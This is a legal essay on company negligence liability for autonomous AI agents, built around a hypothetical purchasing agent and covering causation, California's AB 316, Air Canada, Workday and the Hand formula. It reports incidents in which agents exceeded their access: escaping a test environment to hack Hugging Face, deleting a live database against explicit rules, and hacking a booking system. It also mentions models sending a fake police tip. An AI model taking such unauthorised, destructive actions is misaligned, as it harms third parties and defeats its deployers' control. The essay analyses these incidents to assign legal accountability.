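# Company liability for deploying autonomous AI agents without adequate testing, guardrails or vulnerability remediation

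## What does a negligence claim over an AI agent involve?

Negligence law makes a person or company pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which people who have been harmed sue for money. Negligence law applies to companies that build or use AI agents, as it does to drivers, surgeons and landlords. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, without human approval of each step. Agents now run code, buy goods, move money and log in to other companies' systems, and some have caused unintended losses. In the United States, negligence is the obvious claim for someone who suffers such a loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies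 to AI developers under existing law.

### The agent and the companies behind it

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an AI agent in its purchasing department. The agent can read the department's email, look up orders in the accounting system and send payments from the company's bank account. A clerk tells it to pay the week's supplier bills. One of the emails contains a fake invoice for $80,000. It has the name and logo of a timber yard that the furniture maker buys from, but the bank account on it belongs to a fraudster. The agent matches the name to its list of suppliers, replaces the account number on file with the one on the invoice and pays. Nobody notices until the timber yard calls to ask for its money.

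A chatbot given the same email would have produced a summary, perhaps a misleading one, and the clerk would still have had to send the payment through the bank's website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, makes the same distinction between chatbots, which often do harm when a person acts on their output, and agents, which can do harm directly. To be included, a system had to work with little human oversight; break a broad objective into steps and make at least three tool calls on its own; have write access to a computer, so that it could change things; and cope with vague instructions across related tasks. The purchasing agent would more or less meet these criteria, though the index would still have left it out for doing only one kind of work. Negligence law has no such cut-off, and a narrow agent with access to a bank account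 can lose as much money as a general one.

Several parties had a role in the $80,000 payment. The model developer trained the large language model that reads the email and selects the next step. The agent developer built the purchasing product around that model, wrote its standing instructions, connected it to payment tools and sold it. A company that does both jobs is simply called the developer. The furniture maker is the deployer, the party that puts an agent to work, connects it to systems and gives it permissions. A cloud host runs the servers. The clerk is the user, the person who gives the agent a task. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer can be both deployer and user. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a weakness in one model can affect many companies' products.

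An AI agent cannot be the defendant, because a court can order only a legal person to pay, meaning a human being, a company or another body that can own property and answer a lawsuit. The agent also has no money. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out the English position on harms that nobody caused deliberately. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, a law firm's account of the statement, says it starts from the principle that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so liability has to attach to a person or a company. Some US states have put a similar rule into statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or both, counts four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and lists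 human accountability for harm among the motives. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature because they close the question of personhood for good, but it does not propose that people should sue AI systems.

### The elements of the claim

A plaintiff must prove five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means a likelihood of more than 50 percent, according to an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare. Negligence is mostly judge-made state law, so the elements are worded and applied differently from state to state. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law* project on AI, which the institute's council approved in October 2024, is meant to derive common principles for AI harm from existing tort doctrine.

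**Duty** is a legal obligation to take care towards the person who suffered the harm. The duty is broad for injury to people and damage to property but narrow for purely financial loss, which is a problem for the furniture maker because it lost only money. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under present doctrine the consumer has no negligence claim, because the developer had no duty to guard against that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. That would help the defrauded consumer, but it would do less for the furniture maker, whose agent was the one deceived. Ramakrishnan also proposes a duty based on clear expectations of safe performance, which fits the false invoice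 better. The bar on claims for financial loss has exceptions, and the discussion below assumes that one applies to the furniture maker.

**Breach** means conduct below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires in the circumstances. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the usual considerations are how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be, and how burdensome adequate safeguards would have been. A careful bookkeeper who receives new bank details by email calls the supplier on the old number before paying. If the agent developer built a product that skips this check, and adding it would have been cheap, the furniture maker has a good argument for breach.

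A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent merely because its agent paid a forged invoice. The agent's mistake may still be evidence of negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior draws a comparison with an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may reasonably infer fault from the event itself, without access to the underlying data. It is less clear how far that reasoning extends to a forged invoice, which might have fooled a person too.

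Under the "but for" test of **factual cause**, a lapse caused the loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. A telephone call to the timber yard would have exposed the fraud, so the missing check caused the loss. Suppose instead that the developer's only lapse was failing to test the agent's arithmetic. That may well have been careless, but the claim would fail because the invoice added up correctly and the money would have gone anyway.

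**Legal cause**, which US lawyers often call proximate cause, limits liability to harm that the company could have foreseen. This element is the hardest to apply to agents. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems can take actions that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developer nor deployer could entirely foresee. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, adds that the developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce from a new input, and the user cannot predict the sequence of tools that an agent will use to carry out a loose instruction. If a plaintiff had to show that the company foresaw the exact sequence, few claims over agents would succeed.

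Foreseeability usually requires only that a reasonable company would have expected harm of this general kind, and false invoices were a known risk before computers existed. *Acting with AI* accepts that such general foresight helps to establish a duty, but objects that it does not settle how a court should divide the fault among several parties. Legal cause would be a harder question if the agent, unable to find an order to match the invoice, had got into the timber yard's own ordering system to look for one.

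**Damage** is the actual loss. Here it is $80,000 and perhaps the cost of trying to trace the money. If the bank had stopped the transfer, there would be no loss to compensate, even if everyone had been careless. But if a later invoice did cause a loss, the near miss would be proof that the company already knew of the problem.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that these old tools are good enough, and that statutes written for a particular technology tend to become outdated and protect incumbents. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, but with the changes to the duty of care described above, and warns that liability after the event cannot replace regulation before it. The false invoice gives some support to both positions, because breach and causation need no new doctrine but duty might.

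### Customers, strangers and governments

The furniture maker bought the agent, so it has a contract with the agent developer, and the contract may set out who bears the cost of a wrong payment. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, another law firm's note on the English statement, points out that contracts will often allocate risk between an AI provider and its user, and that the difficult cases are those without a contract.

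The timber yard has no contract with the agent developer. Suppose the agent did get into the yard's ordering system and erased a month of orders. The yard can still sue in negligence, because the general duty of care does not come from contract. Another Lawfare article explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, though a contract can sometimes limit it. If the furniture maker agreed to cap the developer's liability at $10,000, the cap may well bind the furniture maker, but it does not bind the yard, which agreed to nothing. The yard would, however, have to show that erased records count as damaged property. Otherwise it faces the same narrow duty for financial loss, and it has no contract to sue under instead. Axios describes a real case involving an outsider, in which an Australian asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent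 allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

All of these are private claims, in which the person who suffered a loss seeks compensation, but governments sue for other reasons. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state also wants civil penalties, which are not based on Hugging Face's losses. They would be $2,500 for each proven violation, according to *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026).

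The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In September 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says the inquiry covers the safety controls on agents, and quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson comparing an agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do.

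A regulator of this kind does not have to prove the five elements of negligence. If the agent developer had advertised that its product catches every forged invoice, knowing that it did not, the FTC could bring a deception case before any customer lost money. The furniture maker would gain nothing directly from a penalty, but the case might produce evidence it could use. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, and private plaintiffs may want the same documents. Private suits can also serve a public purpose. For example, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the intrusion two months before California did (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

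### Other grounds for a claim, and the three failures

Negligence is one of several grounds on which the furniture maker might sue. Breach of contract requires a broken promise but usually no proof of carelessness. If the developer promised that the agent would confirm every change of bank details, it is enough that the agent did not. Strict liability makes a company pay however careful it was. Product liability, which is sometimes strict, covers harm from defective products, but Ramakrishnan notes that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. From December 2026, a new European Union directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

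In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. For now, US plaintiffs will mostly have to rely on negligence. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful, and that plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

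For the false invoice, that could mean inadequate testing, such as running the agent on a thousand genuine invoices but never on a forged one. It could mean an unrepaired vulnerability, if another customer reported in March that the agent accepts new bank details from any email and it still did in June. Or it could mean insufficient guardrails, which are measures that limit what an agent does, including instructions, permissions, approval steps, filters and monitoring. No guardrail stopped the agent from paying $80,000 to an account that the furniture maker had never used, though a rule that sent such payments to the clerk for approval would have taken only a few minutes a week. The furniture maker could perhaps have switched on such a rule itself, and the developer's lawyers will argue this. Public documents will seldom show which of these failures happened, so a plaintiff will usually need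 the company's internal records. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products.

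## Can a company say that the agent acted on its own?

Suppose again that, while looking for an order to match the invoice, the purchasing agent gets into the timber yard's system and erases a month of orders. The yard sues the agent developer and the furniture maker. Both reply that they never told the agent to enter anyone else's system, that nobody expected it to, and that the agent itself chose to do it.

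This is usually a weak defence in negligence, because the yard's complaint is about what the companies did before the agent acted. It is stronger under laws that require intent. A California statute now forbids the plainest version of the defence, but part of it survives there.

### The defence at its strongest

The companies' lawyers would make three arguments. The first is that nobody ordered the intrusion, and the agent's written instructions may even have prohibited it. The second is that nobody foresaw it, because the agent worked out its own steps from inputs that neither company had seen. The third is that the agent's choice came between the companies' conduct and the loss, much as a burglar's choice comes between a shop's sale of a crowbar and the break-in.

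*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Brinsa argues that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it. The token could delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require a second step.

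The argument that nobody ordered the act matters most where the law requires intent, as the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the present statute for such hacks. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But that substitution adds the missing element, because an employee has a state of mind that a prosecutor can prove. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warns in *Trump's AI liability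 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable.

Negligence does not require intent. A driver who unintentionally hits a cyclist while reading a text message is still liable. Weil's warning partly applies to negligence, however, because if everyone involved took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the victim has no negligence claim against any of them.

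### Foreseeability and superseding cause

The argument about foresight depends on how precisely a company must foresee the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workmen left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because people could foresee that a lamp might burn a child.

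In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the court reached the opposite result. Oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour, caught fire during welding work and damaged a wharf. The court held that those responsible for the ship did not have to pay for the fire damage because, on the evidence, they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn.

US law has a similar limit. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, confines liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. So the yard has to identify a lapse that created a risk of the kind of harm that occurred. If the agent developer was careless to let a purchasing agent run any code and reach any website, one of the reasons is the risk that the agent would break into a supplier's system. If the only lapse was to leave out the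 check on new bank details, the risk was that the agent would pay a fraudster, which is a different kind of harm from erased orders.

Much will then depend on how the lawyers describe what happened, because harm is easier to call foreseeable when it is described broadly ("the agent went beyond its task and destroyed data") than when it is described in detail ("the agent hacked a timber yard to reconcile an invoice"). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues for a broad description. It treats an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, so a company cannot rely on that unpredictability to deny foresight. This argument is persuasive against a company that gave an agent wide powers knowing that it could not predict how the agent would use them. Taken literally, however, it would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer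 limit liability. The paper also argues for a system of registration and legal controls for agents, and much of its case law is Australian or English.

The causation argument relies on the doctrine of superseding cause. An intervening act happens after the defendant's careless conduct and contributes to the harm. If the act is extraordinary enough, a court treats it as superseding, and the defendant is no longer liable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a contractor had left a roadside excavation in New York without a proper barrier. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, splashing a worker with boiling enamel. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because a car entering the site was the danger that a barrier would have guarded against.

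By the same reasoning, the fraudster's forgery of the $80,000 invoice does not excuse a developer who left out a check on new bank details. That check exists because people forge invoices.

An agent's own choice is even less likely to count as a superseding cause. Intervening acts normally come from outside, such as from another person, an animal or the weather, whereas the companies themselves set the agent to work. Similarly, a lift manufacturer cannot argue that the lift's own movement was an intervening act. The companies could reply that an agent, unlike a lift, selects its next step from thousands of possibilities. Even if a court accepted that distinction, it would still have to decide whether the agent's choice was of a foreseeable kind, so the causation argument depends mostly on foreseeability.

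Human actions can still break the chain of causation. If the furniture maker had removed the developer's approval step and given the agent a stolen password, the developer would have a serious argument that these actions were a superseding cause, or at least that the furniture maker should bear most of the loss.

### Earlier incidents

What a company could reasonably expect an agent to do has changed since 2024. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent carried out such a hack could say that it did not know an agent could do that. Kajunju was talking about the hacking statute, where the argument is open to doubt because a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that its own agent is breaking into a particular one. The argument fits negligence better, since the test there is what a reasonable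 company would have expected. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions put that kind of harm within what a deployer knows or ought to know.

Each reported incident makes it harder for AI companies, including the one that reported it, to claim that the next one surprised them, and there are now many such reports. Johnson wrote in October 2026 that escapes and intrusions had become "seemingly routine" within weeks. Stanciuc reports that a White House task force told AI companies that month to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing.

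However, US courts generally admit an earlier accident as proof that a defendant had notice of a danger only if it was substantially similar to the later one. The PocketOS deletion is good evidence against a company that leaves powerful credentials within reach of a coding agent. It is much weaker evidence that a purchasing agent might break into a supplier's system. The Hugging Face intrusion is closer to that case, although it began in a test of hacking skills. It also matters who the defendant is, because a model developer can hardly say that it missed the reports on Hugging Face, while a furniture maker might.

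Jurors may be less careful about these distinctions, since they will already know what happened. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

### California's AB 316

California has ruled out the simplest form of this defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers model developers, agent developers, deployers and users. The statute's definition of artificial intelligence is broad enough to include both chatbots and agents.

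Subsection (c) still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under comparative fault, a court or jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility. The furniture maker can therefore blame the developer, and both can blame a fraudster, but neither can attribute a share of the responsibility to the agent.

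Earlier versions of the bill had no subsection (c). TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), says in response that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut their evidence. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments of 2 September 2025 then clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

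This is why the plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, even though AB 316 removes one defense. The agent developer could still win if it had tested for intrusions, restricted the agent's network access and watched its activity. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

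The line between the forbidden argument and the permitted ones is less clear. A company cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent decided to enter the yard's system, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected a purchasing agent to do this and offer its test results as evidence, even though the facts behind both arguments are much the same. Subsection (c) adds to the uncertainty by listing causation and foreseeability under affirmative defences, which a defendant normally has to prove, although in negligence the plaintiff has to prove them. Judges will probably look at whether the defendant offers evidence about its own conduct and knowledge or only blames the software.

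The practical effect may be small. The Judiciary Committee's analysis found no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. But the Senate Appropriations Committee thought the prohibition might encourage some people to sue who otherwise would not have, and one of the suits over the Hugging Face intrusion already relies on it.

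### Air Canada, Workday and Google

The Judiciary Committee gave one example of a company trying this defence, the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same website said that passengers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund. It told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot.

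The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to be an argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Those words are Rivers' summary of an argument the airline never explained, though many accounts attribute them to the airline. Rivers called it a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

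*Moffatt* is useful against a company that tries to disown its software, but it is of little help when an agent erases a supplier's orders. The chatbot only made a statement, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone relies on. Air Canada did not say what kind of system the chatbot was. Nobody argued about foreseeability, and Rivers found a lack of care without examining how the airline had tested the chatbot. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal, where an employee represented the airline, and it does not bind any US court.

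A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 over the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, which resembles Air Canada's point about the linked page. This ruling is also about statements. It supports the view that a company's AI output is the company's own, but it does not decide who is liable when an agent takes an unexpected action in someone else's system.

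*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, is closer to the problem of agents because the software allegedly screened people instead of only talking to them. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another legal basis for holding it liable. According to *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was its customers' "agent", because they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

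The "agent" in that ruling is Workday, a company, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court did not hold that software can be an agent in this sense. It also has not decided whether Workday discriminated, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The case rests on discrimination statutes, not negligence. Its main importance for AI agents is the idea that a supplier may be directly liable when customers hand over a whole function to its product.

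Rulings in the case have continued to go mostly in Mobley's favor. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law and the federal disability statute. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* adds that in July a judge refused to let Workday appeal early over age discrimination claims, saying an early appeal would not advance the litigation.

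### The FTC chairman's position

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has given the clearest official rejection of the defence. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk of agents that break loose and have desires of their own. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, quotes him as saying that in many cases where companies announced a loss of control, audit trails show that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

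The comparison to a hammer works best where someone gave a harmful instruction. Johnson reports that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading AI company told its agents to hack victims, or even suggested it. Both accounts can be true if a company told an agent to find and exploit weaknesses during a test and the agent then did so outside the test. The comparison fits poorly with PocketOS, where the written rules prohibited what the agent did, and with the furniture maker's clerk, who asked only for the bills to be paid.

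Ferguson took a narrower view of liability two years earlier, as a commissioner. The FTC had accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to deceive consumers, because one of its tools could write fake product reviews. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify any published false review. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to break the law. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

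The two positions are compatible because Rytr's case was about what customers might do with a tool, while the Austin remarks were mainly about companies running agents themselves. A developer that sells an agent to thousands of businesses could still quote the dissent in its defence, although each published incident gives it more "reason to know".

Neither Ferguson's remarks nor the dissent is binding law, even if the agency later came to agree with the dissent. The FTC's inquiry has more immediate consequences. The agency plans to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies have used to investigate incidents, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The inquiry could bring out the audit trails that Ferguson's argument depends on, though it is not a finding that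 anyone broke the law.

### The comparison with an employee

Schneier, a security technologist, would also hold companies responsible, but where Ferguson sees AI agents as mere tools, Schneier sees them as agents of whoever deploys them and thinks the law should treat them like a company's human staff. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, it should be liable for the same mistakes by an AI. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

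The two views have very different legal consequences. The owner of a tool normally pays only for their own carelessness or intentional wrongdoing. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised them perfectly. If a human purchasing clerk had broken into the timber yard's system to find an order, the yard would argue that the clerk was trying to do the furniture maker's work, however badly, and that the furniture maker must pay.

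This rule is hard to extend to software. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed, and an AI agent cannot commit a wrong because it has no legal duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) accordingly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent, as in Ohm's substitution. But agents make different mistakes from people. An agent that handles ten thousand invoices without an arithmetical error may still accept a forgery that a new clerk would have questioned, and a clerk may not be the right standard for either checking arithmetic or spotting forgeries.

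The rule's limits are also hard to apply to AI agents. An employer can escape liability when an employee acts for purely private purposes, such as settling a grudge. An agent has no private purposes, so almost everything it did could count as work. The deployer would then be liable for practically any wrongful act. That is close to strict liability, which Calo doubts courts will impose on AI makers under current law.

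It is also unclear who the employer would be. The furniture maker gave the agent its work, but the agent developer wrote its standing instructions and the model developer trained the model that chose each step. A company is usually not liable for the negligence of an outside contractor it hires, so the furniture maker might argue that the agent was more like a contractor than an employee.

A narrower comparison avoids most of these problems. Employers are also liable for their own negligence in hiring and supervising people. A company that gives a new bookkeeper control of its bank account without checking references, and then never looks at the payments, has been careless whether or not the bookkeeper is legally an employee. The yard could make the same complaint about an untested agent with unrestricted internet access, without having to show that the agent was an employee.

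## How do courts decide what reasonable care requires?

To win on that complaint, the yard has to show what a reasonable company would have done before giving the agent internet access, and that the furniture maker or the developer did less. With no fixed list of precautions, US courts consider what a missing precaution would have cost and prevented, what other companies in the trade do, and what statutes and published standards require. Most published standards for AI agents are new, and few are binding.

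### The Carroll Towing test

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A deckhand and a harbourmaster had adjusted the mooring lines of six barges, which then broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

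Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The barge's owner was the claimant, so its own carelessness reduced its compensation. It recovered the full loss from the collision but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

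Hand put no numbers into the formula. He said that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times, and that no general rule determines when an absence is careless. The court held only that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. Similarly, an approval step may be essential for an agent that can delete a live database, even if it would be unnecessary for one that edits a test copy.

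Courts use the Hand formula less than its fame suggests. Wright's *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and argues that courts instead apply standards of justice based on the parties' rights and relationships. Judges do not usually explain the formula to juries, according to Pandya's *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (2025), and Hand himself later cautioned that its factors are hard to estimate. Judges normally tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But lawyers still use the formula to organise their arguments about a missing precaution, and a company can use it to identify what it should find out before deploying an agent.

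### An approval step in numbers

Suppose a company's agent does 100,000 tasks a year on customers' databases and destroys data in 0.01 percent of those tasks. That is ten losses a year at an average cost of $50,000 each, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Having an employee approve each task beforehand would cost $200,000 a year and cut the number of losses from ten to one.

Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P must be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm, since the approval step would not remove the whole risk. The step would prevent nine losses, worth $450,000, at a cost of $200,000, so a company that leaves it out is negligent on this test. Because the step would have prevented nine losses in ten, a plaintiff can probably also show that it would have prevented the loss in question.

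A court should make the comparison at the margin, by asking what each further precaution adds to the ones before it. Suppose the company could instead require approval only for commands that delete or overwrite data. Few tasks include such a command, so this costs $20,000 a year, and it cuts the ten losses to two.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Losses per year | Expected loss | Extra cost over the row above | Extra saving over the row above |
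|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $500,000 | – | – |
| Approval of deletions only | $20,000 | 2 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Approval of every task | $200,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 |

Requiring approval for every task is worthwhile compared with doing nothing. But it costs $180,000 more than requiring approval only for deletions and prevents just one more loss of $50,000, so the test does not require it. A company that already requires approval for deletions therefore has a good answer to a claim over either of the two remaining losses. This answer isn't available to a company with no approval step, because the plaintiff can choose which missing precaution to complain about and will usually choose a cheap one.

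Some precautions are worth more together than separately. In one of Pandya's examples, a railway could fit its engines with spark arresters for $50,000 or a water tank for $15,000, and neither alone would save as much as it cost. Together they would cost $65,000 and save $89,500. Similarly, a log of the files an agent has deleted is of little use without a backup to restore them from, and staff may not know they need the backup until they read the log.

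The burden also includes lost business. If customers pay for speed, and waiting for approval would cost the company $300,000 in profit, the full burden of approving every task is $500,000, and the step fails the test even when compared with doing nothing. Companies that sell agents will often make this argument, since working without human approval is the main attraction of the product. But they will need evidence of the lost sales, and the argument is weak against a precaution that interrupts only a few tasks.

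### When nobody knows the probability

A company that deploys a new agent rarely knows its failure rate, but it can calculate the rate at which a precaution would pay for itself. If each loss costs $50,000, requiring approval of every task pays for itself, compared with doing nothing, when it prevents at least four losses a year. Because approval catches nine in ten losses, it breaks even if the agent would otherwise cause about 4.4 losses a year, or one in every 22,500 tasks.

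Requiring approval can be justified even when the most likely rate is below that point. Suppose the company's engineers see a 90 percent chance that the agent destroys data once in 100,000 tasks and a 10 percent chance that it does so once in 1,000. The most likely rate is far below break-even. But the expected number of losses is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 a year, and approval would prevent about 9.8 of them, worth $490,500. The 10 percent chance of the higher rate is therefore enough to justify the precaution. A jury probably won't do this sum, but it may well reason that the company knew its estimate could be badly wrong and had an affordable safeguard.

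The size of the loss can be just as uncertain. If one deletion in a thousand destroys something worth $100 million, the average loss rises from $50,000 to about $150,000, and the break-even failure rate falls to one in 67,500 tasks.

A company can be careless in not knowing how often its agent fails. If it could have learned the rate from affordable tests, testing was a precaution it failed to take. But it would learn little from a thousand runs without a failure if the failure happens once in 22,500 tasks.

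Courts will make mistakes with such uncertain figures, and companies will take this into account. In Weil's example, a $900 precaution is worth $1,000 because it reduces the risk of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point. A company that cares only about its own costs will pay for the precaution only if it expects a court to hold it liable more than 90 percent of the time. Small errors can instead lead a company to take extra care, to reduce the chance that a court wrongly blames it. The errors are likely to be large with agents, so the threat of a negligence suit may produce less care than the formula calls for.

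### Do an agent's benefits excuse its risks?

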